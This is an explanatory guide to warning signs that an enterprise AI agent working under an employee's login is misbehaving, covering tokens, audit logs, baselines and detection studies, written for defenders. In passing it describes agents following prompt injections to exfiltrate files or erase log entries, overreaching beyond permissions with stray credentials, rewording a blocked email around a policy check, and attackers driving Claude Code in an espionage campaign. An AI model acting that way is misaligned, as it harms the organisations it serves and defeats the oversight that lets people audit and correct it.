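# Warning signs that an enterprise AI agent acting under a person's identity is behaving dangerously

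## How an AI agent comes to act under a person's name

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which it uses to carry out a task over many steps. Unlike a chatbot, which only replies with text, an agent can open files, change a record and email the result to a colleague. Companies already use such agents widely. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports that 67% of the organisations that answered a survey for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, used task-automation agents.

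An agent needs access to company systems to do this work, and it often gets that access by borrowing an employee's. The systems then log the employee as the one who opened the file or sent the message. If the agent does harm, the log names an employee who may have been away from the computer at the time. Security teams therefore have to detect the problem from how the account behaves. There are five main warning signs: inhuman speed or volume, sessions in two distant places at once, unfamiliar outbound links and images, access beyond the person's rights, and reports that contradict the state of the system.

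### One task from request to report

In this invented example, Ruth Calder is a finance analyst in London at a food wholesaler with forty regular suppliers. Every month, each supplier puts a statement of what it is owed into a shared folder, and Ruth has to check the statements against the purchase ledger, the wholesaler's own database of its debts. The job used to take her two days by hand, but now she gives it to an agent that runs on rented cloud servers in Virginia. Martin Pryce, the financial controller, receives the result, and Dilys Shaw, on the security team, watches the logs.

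On the third working day of the month, Ruth types a request for the agent to reconcile last month's statements, mark each account in the ledger and send Martin a summary. She is the requester, the person on whose behalf the agent is working at that moment. The agent's software passes her request to the language model along with a list of tools. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) explains that a tool is often a wrapper around an existing programming interface, with a description of its function and inputs, so that a model can select it to query a database or send an email. The model cannot open a folder by itself. It writes a text request for the folder, the software fetches the contents and adds them to the model's input, and the model writes its next request. Each such request to another system is a tool call. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and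 Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the same loop in general terms. The agent takes in instructions, gathers further material based on them, processes it, perhaps acts, and returns a response. It may gather material several times before it finishes.

On a normal run, Ruth's agent makes 123 tool calls in eleven minutes. One lists the folder, forty open the statements, forty look up the matching ledger accounts, forty mark each account "agreed" or "query", one saves a workbook and one emails Martin. The email has no recipients outside the company, and its only link is to the workbook in the company's document store. The agent then reports to Ruth that 37 accounts agree and three need a query.

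That report matches the ledger, which is the system of record for this job, meaning the database or service whose contents settle what happened. If the agent had claimed to have marked forty accounts and the ledger showed only thirty marked, the claim would be a false success, which is when an agent says a task is done but the system of record shows that it is not.

In the normal run, Ruth's own session reaches the company's systems from London and the agent's reaches them from Virginia, so the two have different egress addresses (the network addresses from which sessions appear to come). Ruth's entitlement, the set of resources she may use at a given time, covers the supplier folder and the purchase ledger but not the payroll.

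### Four forms of access

The agent presents a token with most tool calls. A token is a digital pass that a system accepts in place of a password until the token expires or someone revokes it. The name on the token largely determines the name in the system's log.

Under impersonation, the agent uses the requester's own login or token, and only the requester appears in the record. An employee may simply paste a password into the agent's settings, which NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on identity for agents, calls a common pattern. Impersonation also happens when an agent runs on an employee's laptop under the employee's account, or clicks and types in a web browser as a person would. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), an internet standard for trading one token for another, formally defines impersonation as meaning that A "is indistinguishable from B" within the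 rights that the token covers. The standard adds that those rights may be narrow and short-lived. A company can therefore limit what an impersonating agent can do and still have no trace of the agent in its log. Zohaib Ahmed, who heads the detection company Resemble AI, says in Help Net Security's *AI agent detection signals that still work when agents look human* (2026) that an agent using an employee's credentials looks like "that person being very busy" in most logs.

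In delegated access, the agent uses rights granted by the requester, and the record names both. In Jones and colleagues' scheme, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token can carry the names of both the person who granted the rights and the agent that used them. South wants this to replace impersonation because every action can then be traced to a person and a particular agent. But adoption is patchy. The standard does not require token-issuing servers to name both parties, and McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a proposal for filling this gap, notes that existing specifications still lack one consistent way to represent the relationship between person and agent.

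In a third arrangement, the agent uses a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person and which several programs or agents may share. The log then records the account, but not which agent used it or for whom. SC Media's *Your AI agent can't be authenticated by a password reset email* describes a typical case, in which the account has administrator rights, somebody renews the token when they remember, and nobody can tell which actions the agent took on its own and which it took for a real user.

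The company can also give each agent its own identity, so that the record names that agent. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued joint guidance on agents with the National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of four allied countries (CISA, 2026). According to Enterprise Security Tech, the guidance recommends giving every agent its own identity. This identity alone does not show who made the request, so the company also has to link the agent to its requester, in practice by combining the agent's identity with delegated access. A clear record does not make the access safe, since an agent with excessive permissions can approve a payment under its own name and the entry will look normal.

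Most companies seem to use a mixture of identities for their agents. In Baron's survey, where respondents could give more than one answer, 52% said their agents used an application or workload identity (one that belongs to a piece of running software), 43% a shared service account, 36% a dedicated identity and 31% a human user's identity; 12% were unsure. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that the survey had 228 respondents and that Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for it and helped to write the questions. The survey is still decent evidence that borrowed identities are common. It is poor evidence that two-thirds of companies cannot see what their agents do, because the 68% behind the title are those who could not tell agent from human actions "very clearly", and 69% agreed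 that they could trace an agent's actions back to whoever or whatever set them off.

Ruth's employer has a mixture too. The document store and the mail system support delegated access and record both Ruth's name and the agent's. The ledger is older and accepts only Ruth's login, so the 80 tool calls that touch it, out of 123 in total, appear in its log as Ruth's alone.

### The baseline, and what an agent does to it

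Security teams have long looked for misuse of valid logins, because a thief with a stolen password can log in normally. They usually compare an account's current activity with that account's past activity. Software records when the account is active, which places and devices it connects from, how many files it opens and which systems it uses. After some weeks the team has a baseline, the measured range of normal behaviour for one person, agent or kind of task. When the account's activity falls outside that range, the software raises an alert and somebody investigates. Vendors sell this as user and entity behaviour analytics.

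The method assumes that a human account represents one person whose habits change slowly. An agent working under the same name breaks that assumption, and no single daily limit suits two such different workers. Say Ruth opens thirty to fifty records on an ordinary day, and on the third working day of the month the agent opens another eighty in her name within minutes. The first time this happens, Dilys gets a false alarm, an alert raised by harmless activity. If she then raises the limit to 130 records a day to stop the alarms, the limit is eighty records higher than Ruth needs on every other day of the month, and a thief could copy seventy supplier files on one of those days without exceeding it.

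The obvious fix is to give the agent its own baseline. TechRadar's *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, an opinion piece by the marketing chief of the security firm Mimecast, argues that baselines work well for agents too, since a hijacked agent departs from its pattern much as a hijacked account does. That is plausible for a job like Ruth's, which repeats every month, but less so for an agent that takes whatever work people give it. Pankit Desai, who heads the security firm Sequretek, told PCQuest that a traditional service account supports a defined process, whereas an agent interprets instructions and chooses its own actions. A single instruction can also trigger many actions. South gives the example of an agent that might make hundreds of calls in seconds when told to reallocate an advertising budget.

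For agents with varied work, the task is probably the better baseline. In Desai's example, an agent meant to update one database table starts deleting entries or creating users, which its permissions may allow but its job does not require. Either kind of baseline needs logs that separate the agent's calls from the person's, and the basic record does not separate them under impersonation.

### Five causes behind any one sign

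Even a well-measured departure from the baseline is only a reason to investigate, and does not prove that anyone, or anything, meant harm. This was already true of human staff. TechTarget's *Agentic AI's role in amplifying and creating insider risks* cites a report by the research firm Ponemon that attributed 53% of insider incidents to negligence or error, 20% to compromised or manipulated users, and 27% to malice. When an agent also uses the account, there are more possible explanations. For example, an alert that one employee's account has read nine hundred files overnight could have at least five quite different causes.

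The agent may be acting on a prompt injection, which is text placed in a document, email or web page that the agent treats as an instruction. The requester's words and the contents of every file the agent opens reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably distinguish an instruction from a passage that merely reads like one. A sentence buried in an incoming document can therefore cause the agent to collect files for an outsider. The aim is often exfiltration, moving data out of the organisation without permission, and the attacker does not need to steal a password because the agent already has access. *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,000 security and engineering staff by the password-management company 1Password, in which 47% of the developers said they had seen an agent take an unintended action after following buried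 instructions. The figure does not separate trivial mishaps from serious ones.

Agents sometimes overreach in pursuit of their task even when nobody has attacked them. NIST warns that an agent with a broad instruction may try one path after another, use tools or data that nobody expected it to use, and even pick up forgotten credentials to widen its access. An agent looking for one missing figure might read an entire archive. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models and found that in ten runs an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. One model accounted for 17 of the 19 actions. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions that this incident and similar ones at OpenAI and Anthropic arose in evaluations with reduced safeguards or permissive conditions, not in ordinary commercial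 use. The incidents show that agents can overreach badly, but not how often an agent would do so in routine work such as reconciling invoices.

Stolen credentials are the old explanation and still a possible one. Many tokens work for anyone who presents them, and people leave them in configuration files and logs. An intruder who has copied the agent's token, or the employee's, can read the files directly, so the agent may have done nothing. It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether the agent or an intruder is responsible. Jon Baker of AttackIQ, a firm that tests security defences, says in IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent* that an outside attacker working through an agent might not look very different from a company's own agent pushing against its limits.

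Sometimes an administrator sets the wrong permissions, and an agent doing exactly what the requester asked can still reach files it should never have had access to. Three-quarters of Baron's respondents agreed that agents often get more access than their tasks need. One IT operations manager in the 1Password survey described an agent that drew data from the wrong system because its permissions were too broad. The company issued inaccurate reports and took a while to find the source of the errors. Each of the agent's requests would have looked valid to the system that supplied the data.

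The nine hundred files may also be a legitimate month-end job, since harmless automation can look alarming. Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (2026) describes one such case, using data from the security vendor Cequence. The day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent in September 2026, new traffic appeared on a telecom carrier's websites. Within three weeks it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. It signed in as customers, passed the second login check, read bills and put devices into shopping carts, and it identified itself as an ordinary desktop browser. The accounts belonged to customers rather than employees, but the defenders faced the same problem. Cequence scored more than 270,000 of the transactions as automated but not malicious, and the carrier let the traffic continue under monitoring.

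## Separating the agent's actions from the person's in the logs

Dilys cannot tell which of these explanations is right while the logs record the agent's actions and Ruth's under the same name, so she has to separate them first. To do that, she needs to list the agents in use, collect records of their actions, mark each action as the person's or the agent's, and join the records by session and time.

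The list should give each agent's owner, who may assign it work, where it runs, which systems it can reach and how it accesses each one. The entry for Ruth's agent would note that the ledger's log shows only Ruth's name, so that Dilys knows this before any incident.

The agent's software can log every tool call it sends, and each service can log every request it receives. Dilys needs both logs, because an intruder who has copied the agent's token and calls a service directly will appear only in that service's log. The company may also have to set up some logging in advance. According to Microsoft's documentation, the standard audit service covers Microsoft's own Copilot assistants, but a customer has to turn on pay-as-you-go billing to record activity in other firms' AI applications, and the system then keeps those records for 180 days.

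The document store and the mail system put the agent's name on 43 of its 123 tool calls. The other 80 calls went to the ledger, which records them under Ruth's login. Suppose the ledger holds 87 entries under that login for the half-hour in which the agent ran. For each entry, Dilys looks in the agent's own record for a call that did the same thing to the same account within a few seconds. Eighty entries match. Five more came from the London office, where Ruth was answering a supplier's question. The last two, which Dilys still has to investigate, came from Virginia and match nothing in the agent's record. Perhaps the agent's software failed to record two calls, or perhaps somebody else is using the copy of Ruth's login that the agent holds.

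A shared session identifier would spare Dilys most of this work. Microsoft's log schema for Copilot includes user, thread and message identifiers, so an analyst can reassemble a conversation without guessing from timestamps. Ruth's old ledger has no such identifiers, so Dilys has to rely on account numbers and times. If two clocks differ by a minute, she will struggle to match the calls of an agent that makes one about every five seconds.

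### Two names on one token

Under delegated access the service can write both names itself, because the token carries them. Jones and colleagues' token-exchange standard has a field for this, the actor claim, which it abbreviates to "act". (A claim is a statement inside a token that the token's issuer vouches for.) The agent's token for the document store might contain the following:

```
{
  "sub":   "ruth.calder",
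  "act":   { "sub": "statement-agent" },
  "aud":   "document-store",
  "scope": "supplier-statements:read",
  "exp":   1788427800
}
```

The top "sub", short for subject, names Ruth, whose rights the agent is using. The "sub" inside "act" names the agent. The remaining fields restrict the token to one service, to reading supplier statements, and to the time before 09:30 UTC on 3 September 2026, which the standard format expresses as a count of seconds since 1970. When the agent opens a statement, the document store can write a line like this:

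```
09:14:07  requester=ruth.calder  actor=statement-agent  session=8f21
          action=read  object=statement-017  result=allowed
```

Two seconds later the agent looks up the matching account in the ledger, using Ruth's own login. This is impersonation, and the ledger's line would be the same if Ruth had looked up the account herself:

```
09:14:09  user=ruth.calder  action=read  object=account-017  result=allowed
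```

The issuer signs the token, so the agent cannot remove its own name from it undetected. But the service still has to copy that name into its log. A document store that reads only the top-level "sub" field will apply the right permissions but record only Ruth, leaving Dilys no better off than she was with the ledger. So she has to check an actual log line as well as the token.

A log entry may also need more than two names. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that the user who requests a task, the agent that chooses an action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request can all be different parties. An agent may also pass part of its work to another agent. The token standard records this by nesting one "act" inside another, with the current agent outermost. A service must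 ignore the inner names when it decides whether to allow a request, but an investigator can use them to trace the request back. The scheme works less well when several people with different permissions share one agent, as in a team chat channel. South notes that no popular protocol supports this case.

Some products record an agent's actions as a different type of log entry from the person's own. When Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, reads a file for someone, the log shows a Copilot interaction instead of an ordinary file access. Zack Korman, who describes this in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, thinks this is the right design because the user never opened the file directly. But analysts who search only for ordinary file-access events will miss the files that people read through Copilot.

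### What a usable record holds

The names in a log entry show who acted, but detecting each of the five warning signs requires further evidence. The table lists the fields Dilys would want logged for every tool call, with examples from Ruth's monthly job.

| Field | Example from Ruth's job | Sign it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Requester, agent and session | Ruth, statement-agent, 8f21 | All five, since each needs the agent's actions apart from Ruth's |
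| Time | 123 calls in eleven minutes | Inhuman speed or volume |
| Egress address | Virginia for the agent, London for Ruth | Sessions in two distant places |
| Request | "Reconcile last month's statements" | Speed or volume, because the task may explain the burst |
| Authorisation | Read access to supplier statements until 09:30 | Access beyond the requester's rights |
| Tool inputs | The email's recipients, text and links | Unfamiliar outbound links and images |
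| Tool outputs | The ledger's reply to each attempt to mark an account | Reports that contradict the state of the system |
| Policy decision | Allowed, blocked or held for approval, and under which rule | Access beyond the requester's rights, including failed attempts |

Existing products record part of this information. Microsoft's documented audit fields for Copilot include the user, the agent's identifier, each file or message that Copilot accessed, whether it read or changed the item, any policy that blocked it, and a flag for a suspected prompt injection. For the conversation itself, the documented fields are only message identifiers and flags, so an analyst who wants to know which link an answer contained has to find the text elsewhere.

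Recording everything also has a drawback, because a log that keeps the full output of every tool call becomes a second copy of the supplier statements, and of the payroll if an agent ever reaches it. Dilys might keep full inputs for emails and web requests, where a link or a recipient can be the deciding evidence, and only file identifiers for routine reads.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five conditions that a record must meet before anyone can reach a defensible verdict on what an agent did. The first, action recoverability, requires the record to hold every action that matters in enough detail to reconstruct it. A log that lists every database query but omits the terms and results fails this condition.

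Lifecycle coverage means the record also includes the retries, refusals and approvals around an action. In the paper's example, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent changes the wording, and a person approves the second version. A log containing only the sent email would show no sign of a problem, and an auditor could not tell whether the agent had worked around the rule.

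Policy checkability means being able to tell from the record whether the agent obeyed a given rule. Nian and colleagues allow three answers: the agent complied, it broke the rule, or the record is not enough to tell. They prove that when a rule depends on a field that the relevant entries never contain, the answer is always the third, no matter how many events are logged. For example, if the mail log omits recipients, nobody can tell from it whether the agent obeyed a rule against emailing supplier data to outsiders.

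Responsibility attribution requires a log to record the whole chain from the requester, through any agents and tools, to the service. Evidence integrity requires protecting that record against later changes. Ruth's ledger plainly fails on attribution. *Auditable Agents* is a position paper, and its conditions follow from its own definition of a good verdict, so they make a sensible checklist for reviewing a log. However, the paper does not test whether companies that meet them catch more harmful agents.

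### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

An agent with Ruth's rights can change any file that Ruth can change. If its software keeps the log in a folder on her laptop, an attacker who uses prompt injection to make the agent copy supplier files can also make it delete the log entries that show the copying. The agent could also delete them by accident, for instance if someone asked it to free disk space. So the service the agent is using, or a gateway between the agent and its tools, should create the log and send it straight to storage that neither Ruth nor the agent can write to.

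Nian and colleagues define four levels of protection for a record. At the lowest level, there is no protection, and anyone with access can edit an entry without leaving a trace. An append-only log accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to delete or reorder old ones. A hash-chained log adds a hash to each entry, a short fingerprint that software computes from that entry and the one before it. If someone alters line 40, the fingerprints from that line onwards no longer match. At the highest level, the system also signs the entries with a secret key, so an outsider can verify them without trusting the system that produced them.

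The fingerprints need a signature because anyone who can rewrite the whole file can also recompute them. The signature protects nothing if the agent can use the signing key, so the key has to stay outside the agent's environment. Even a signed log proves only that its entries are unchanged, not that the system recorded every event.

Strong protection need not slow the agent down noticeably. Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, a gateway that checks each tool call before it runs and writes signed, hash-chained records. Across 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and less than about 23 milliseconds in 99% of cases, while a language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond. The evidence on security is weaker. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a set that researchers had picked, and it wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, a rate that would produce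 one or two false alarms a month in Ruth's job. Aegis also records the agent that made the call but not the full chain behind it.

A company that loses its logs has few other ways to tell the agent's actions from the person's. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in the text each agent writes, so that an auditor with the right key can later work out which agent wrote which passage. After the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, the method's attribution score was between 21.5% and 24.5%, against at most 4.2% for the alternatives. The method is better than nothing, but it applies only to text, so it would not show which files an agent had opened.

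### Agents that nobody declared

The inventory will miss any agent that an employee installs without telling the security team. Such an agent usually runs on the employee's own computer and impersonates the employee from the start. Canale and Soulis tried to find these agents on Windows computers (*Detecting Shadow AI*, 2026).

A rule that flags every program that keeps a connection open to a remote service and runs commands on the machine will flag a lot of ordinary software as well as agents. When a developer installs a software package, for example, the installer downloads files and runs scripts. Canale and Soulis argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service that has nothing to do with AI. No rule that ignores the identity of the remote service can tell the two apart.

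The detection tool Agent Detector combines two kinds of evidence. It checks whether a program is contacting a known model service, using the service's network address or the list of recently visited names that Windows keeps. It then checks whether the same program has started a command shell, which lets software run commands. Either finding alone is weak evidence, since a plain chat program also contacts a model and an administrator's script also runs commands. Agent Detector also uses evidence from installed software and configuration files, but it does not read prompts or documents.

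For the test, the researchers wrote 12 simulated agents and ran them alongside nine harmless workloads, three of which were behavioural twins. They repeated the set five times. One rule based on behaviour alone found nine of the agents and another found ten, but each also flagged four harmless workloads, including all three twins. Agent Detector found all 12 agents in most runs and flagged none of the harmless workloads. With administrator rights, it found 11 agents.

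These numbers overstate how well the detector works, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. They changed two of its rules after seeing earlier versions' results on the same tests. They tested only 12 agents, so the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 74% to 100%. The test scans also began within seconds of each agent starting, whereas in normal use the detector scans once an hour. Many model services share network addresses with unrelated websites, and the detector can identify those services only while Windows still has the name stored, which was at most five minutes in the tests. An hourly scan will usually miss an agent that opened such a connection long before. When the researchers scanned an agent that connected only occasionally, the detector caught it in 15 of 40 attempts.

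The detector missed some agents. One finished in five seconds, before the scan. Another reached its model through an intermediate server that the detector did not recognize, and a third ran inside a Linux environment on the same computer. The detector also does not cover agents that run entirely in the cloud. Ruth's agent runs in Virginia, so if she had never declared it, a scan of her laptop would not reveal it. The test is good evidence that a security team should look at both the remote service and the activity on the machine, but a clean scan does not prove that a computer has no agent.

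When Agent Detector finds an unapproved agent, it shows the employee a notice that the employee must acknowledge. The event log records the acknowledgement under the employee's identity. Canale and Soulis point out that any program running as that employee could write the same entry. An undeclared agent could therefore record that the employee had read the policy on such agents.

### Agents that use a web browser

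If Ruth's agent used a web browser to sign in to a page with her password and click through it, the server would receive much the same requests as it does from Ruth. A script on the page can collect more evidence of who is using it by recording how the visitor moves the mouse, scrolls and types.

In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (July 2026), Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues tested whether ordinary bot detectors could use such evidence to catch agents. They recorded 1,025 sessions in which the AI model Claude carried out ten web tasks, such as filling in forms and logging in. They trained four detectors to tell human sessions from bot sessions, without any agent sessions in the training data, and then tested them on the agent sessions. A basic neural network classified 39.1% of the agent sessions as human, a more elaborate neural network 34.5%, and a random forest, which takes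 a vote among many decision trees, 30.0%. The fourth detector used XGBoost, another tree-based method, and classified none of them as human.

The researchers next trained models with a third class for agents. Across 30 training runs with three types of model, every agent session in the test data was classified correctly. Choudhary and colleagues blame the two-class design for the earlier errors, because a detector with only human and bot classes has no class for agents. Their results support this only in part, since XGBoost caught every agent with two classes. The three-class models had also been trained on agent sessions, and the two-class detectors had not. They concede in a footnote that a two-class detector would catch agents if its training data labelled them as bots. For a security team, the safer lesson is to train detectors on real agent sessions. The third class is still useful,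 because the team will want to treat an employee's agent differently from a hostile bot.

The researchers had expected to identify agents by a timing pattern, with a pause while the model reasons and then a burst of actions. But their detector still caught every agent when they removed all measures of that pattern. It was detecting Playwright, the software through which Claude controlled the browser, which doesn't produce the continuous stream of small movements and scroll-wheel signals that a hand on a mouse does. The detector also caught all 524 sessions in which the researchers replayed recorded human mouse paths through Playwright.

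This finding limits what Dilys can learn from the detector. The study used one model and one automation route, and the paper predicts that an agent sending its clicks through the operating system would escape detection. The study's bots were also simulated. The paper describes the 39.1% figure as independent of the simulation, but the two-class detectors learned to recognize bots from those simulated sessions, so different bots could have produced a different figure. The study included no real conventional scripts running on Playwright, so it does not show that the detector could tell an AI agent from an ordinary automated test that uses the same software.

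*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) fills some of these gaps. It compares seven browsing agents with 56 students on the same three tasks, whereas Choudhary and colleagues took their human data from people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. The agents typed, scrolled and moved the mouse differently from the students and from one another. Some agents pasted whole passages where a person would type, and some jumped straight to a button without moving the pointer across the page. Wang and colleagues' classifier detected all seven agents, while the commercial bot detection from Cloudflare, a web-security company, detected one. They trained the classifier on the same seven agents, though, and they warn that future agents may behave more like people.

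An employer can use this method only on pages where it can install the recording script. These may include its own web applications but will often exclude services it rents. The employer also has to decide how closely to record its staff's typing and mouse movements.

### Missing entries in vendors' own logs

This separation depends on the services recording what happened, and sometimes they do not. Normally, the audit log showed when Microsoft 365 Copilot accessed a file to summarise it. On 4 July 2025, Korman noticed that the log entry was empty if the user asked Copilot not to link to the file in its answer. An employee about to join a competitor could have read confidential files this way without the log showing it. Korman found the gap by accident while testing his own company's product, so he thought ordinary users had probably triggered it too. He later learned that Michael Bargury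 of the security firm Zenity had reported the same problem a year earlier.

Korman writes that Microsoft rated the flaw "important", told him on 2 August that it would release a full fix on 17 August, and told him on 14 August that it did not plan to inform customers. Both Korman and Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025), published on 22 August, report that Microsoft fixed the flaw. Heise's *AI assistant*, a German news report, confirms that Microsoft had not told the affected customers. The gap is well supported, since Korman published both the request and the resulting log, but the exact date of the fix depends on what Microsoft told him. If a company used Copilot before 18 August 2025, its audit log for that period may be incomplete.

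Microsoft's logs have had other gaps. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026), from the log-monitoring vendor Datadog, reports that Microsoft's tool for building agents failed to log four administrative actions in August and September 2025: changing an agent's login requirement, changing its conversation logging, sharing it and publishing a new version. A person with editing rights could therefore have opened an agent to anonymous visitors and turned off its conversation log without leaving a record of the changes, then extracted its data from outside. The anonymous visits would have produced no Copilot interaction records either, because those require a signed-in user.

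Microsoft reproduced the problem and fixed it by 5 October 2025. In November, Datadog found that two of the four events, changes to the login requirement and to conversation logging, were missing from the logs again. Logging of both was still unreliable in March 2026, when Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the fault. Microsoft has therefore confirmed the original gap, but the evidence that it returned comes only from Datadog's tests. Vendors also add new kinds of events to their logs over time. Microsoft (2025) announced that, between late October and mid-November 2025, its audit log would start to include actions for managing Copilot agents in its admin centre. If Dilys finds no such entry for an earlier date, she cannot tell whether someone took the action.

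Dilys can test for missing entries without waiting for a vendor to announce them. One way is to ask each agent to read a harmless test file, with and without unusual instructions, and then look for the entry. Datadog waited 24 hours for delayed records before counting an event as missing, which seems reasonable. Another way is to compare totals after a normal job. The record from Ruth's agent should show 42 calls to the document store: one to list the folder, 40 to open the statements and one to save the workbook. If the document store's own log has only 41 entries for that session, a record is missing and Dilys can work out which one. She should repeat both checks regularly, because two of Datadog's four events disappeared again within six weeks of the fix.

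## Inhuman speed and bulk activity

Once Dilys can tell the agent's log entries from Ruth's, she can count the agent's entries. An agent collecting files for an outsider usually has to open many files, and a script with a stolen login can send thousands of requests in an hour. But a harmless agent also works much faster than a person, so a high count is weak evidence of danger until Dilys knows what the agent normally does.

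### Five measures and a sliding window

Dilys can calculate five measures of speed and volume from the times, item names and action types in server logs, without the mouse and typing data that browser detectors use.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Ruth's agent on a normal monthly run |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per minute | Actions divided by minutes | About 11 (123 in eleven minutes) |
| Distinct items touched | Number of different files and records, counting each one once | 81 (forty statements, forty ledger accounts and a workbook) |
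| Gap between actions | Median number of seconds from one action to the next | About five seconds |
| Hours without a break | Longest stretch with no pause of more than thirty minutes | 0.2 hours (eleven minutes) |
| Share of actions that delete, export or send | Those actions divided by all actions | Under 1% (one email out of 123 actions) |

Differences between the measures are useful. If a bad connection makes an agent open the same file forty times, the actions per minute go up but the number of distinct items stays at one. A median gap of half a second between actions, sustained for an hour, rules out a person choosing each step. The share of deletions, exports and emails helps distinguish an agent that only reads from one that is moving data. Dilys should record the number of these actions alongside their share, because fifty deletions among 10,000 reads are only 0.5% of the total.

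Each result also depends on the counting period. Suppose an agent exports sixty files between 09:58 and 10:02, and the software counts by the clock hour. The software records about thirty exports in each of two hours, so the burst stays under a limit of fifty an hour. A sliding window avoids this problem. Each time the account does something, the software recalculates the measures over a fixed period ending at that moment. With a sixty-minute window, the count at 10:02 includes all sixty exports.

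Dilys needs to measure activity over time windows of different lengths. In a one-minute window, Ruth's agent makes about 11 calls. Over a 24-hour window, the same run averages 0.09 calls a minute, which looks negligible. But a short window cannot show slow misuse that continues for weeks. Dilys might use windows of one minute, one hour, one day and thirty days at the same time. To count distinct items, the software has to remember which items appeared in each window. Adding up hourly totals would count a file more than once if it appeared in several hours.

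### Human limits and agent baselines

Suppose Ruth, working by hand, has opened at most fourteen records in any ten minutes of the past three months. A limit of thirty in ten minutes would leave her plenty of room, but her agent would exceed it about three minutes into every monthly run.

The agent therefore needs a baseline built from its own past runs. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends monitoring for "machine identities behaving like a very fast, very tireless human". That is good advice for a service account that runs one small job every night, but Ruth's agent behaves this way on a normal working day.

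Separate baselines have their own problems. A new agent has no past runs to compare with. An upgrade to a faster model can halve the gap between actions even though the agent is doing the same work, and Dilys would then have to restart the timing baseline. The number of files a job needs should change much less, which makes volume a steadier measure than speed.

For a regular job, she can calculate the expected number of calls without data from past runs. The monthly reconciliation takes three calls for each supplier and three for the whole job, so forty suppliers need 3 × 40 + 3 = 123 calls. If the wholesaler takes on twenty more suppliers, a run of 183 calls would be normal, even though it is almost 50% larger than any run before it.

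A limit based on human speed still works for sessions logged as the person's own. The document store records the agent's name whenever the agent acts, so a session under Ruth's name alone should show no more activity than Ruth could manage herself. If 300 statements are opened in four minutes during that session, she is not opening them one by one. An undeclared agent or an intruder's script may be responsible, but the cause may also be harmless. The server may log a separate read for every file when someone downloads a folder or when software syncs it to a laptop. Dilys can often identify these cases from the name of the program that made the requests, although an intruder can fake that name.

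The ledger records only Ruth's login, so Dilys first has to remove the entries that match the agent's own record. She can then apply the human limit to the rest. In the earlier example, removing the matches left seven entries in half an hour, including two unexplained ones from Virginia. Seven is far below the limit, so this check would not have caught those two.

### Scoring a run against past runs

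Every Friday, Ruth's agent also checks the week's delivery notes against the suppliers' invoices. In the last nine runs, from smallest to largest, it opened 510, 540, 550, 570, 580, 600, 620, 640 and 660 files. The median is 580.

Dilys also needs to know how much the runs usually differ. She takes the distance of each run from 580, which gives 70, 40, 30, 10, 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80, and finds the median of those distances. The result, 40, is the median absolute deviation. She can then give any new run a robust score:

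```
robust score = 0.6745 × (files in this run − median) ÷ median absolute deviation
```

A run of 600 files is 20 above the median, so it scores 0.6745 × 20 ÷ 40, or about 0.3. A run of 2,400 files is 1,820 above the median and scores about 31. The factor 0.6745 puts the score on the scale of standard deviations, because the median absolute deviation of a normal (bell-shaped) distribution is 0.6745 of a standard deviation.

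A common cut-off is 3.5, which here triggers an alert at 788 files or more. The score of 31 is far above that, but Dilys should not convert it into a probability, because real file counts rarely follow a normal distribution so far from the middle, and nine runs are too few to show what rare, large runs look like.

The score is called robust because one strange run barely affects it. Suppose the largest of the nine runs had opened 2,400 files instead of 660. The median would still be 580 and the median absolute deviation would still be 40, so a second run of 2,400 would still score 31. With an ordinary mean and standard deviation, the first large run would raise the mean to about 779 and the standard deviation to about 609. The second run would score 2.7, below a cut-off of 3, and would not be flagged.

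The formula fails when a job never varies. Ruth's monthly job always opens 40 statements, so its median absolute deviation is zero and the formula would divide by zero. Dilys can set a minimum deviation, perhaps two files. If one new supplier then raises the number of statements to 41, the score is 0.3 and nobody gets an alert.

A high score can also have an innocent cause. After an invoicing error, Ruth might ask the agent to recheck the last four weeks. Four normal weeks come to about 2,320 files, so a run of 2,400 would fit that request. After such an alert, Dilys should first read the request that started the run.

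### GTG-1002, where the speed was plain

Two well-documented cases of AI agents doing harm on a large scale were attacks from outside, rather than cases of an employee's agent going wrong. They give some idea of how an attack looks on these measures, but not of how often an office agent would set off an alert.

The first is an espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002. According to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly thirty organisations and broke into a handful of them. At the campaign's peak, the group made thousands of requests, at a sustained rate of several operations per second. That is at least ten times the pace of Ruth's agent and faster than any person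 could type commands.

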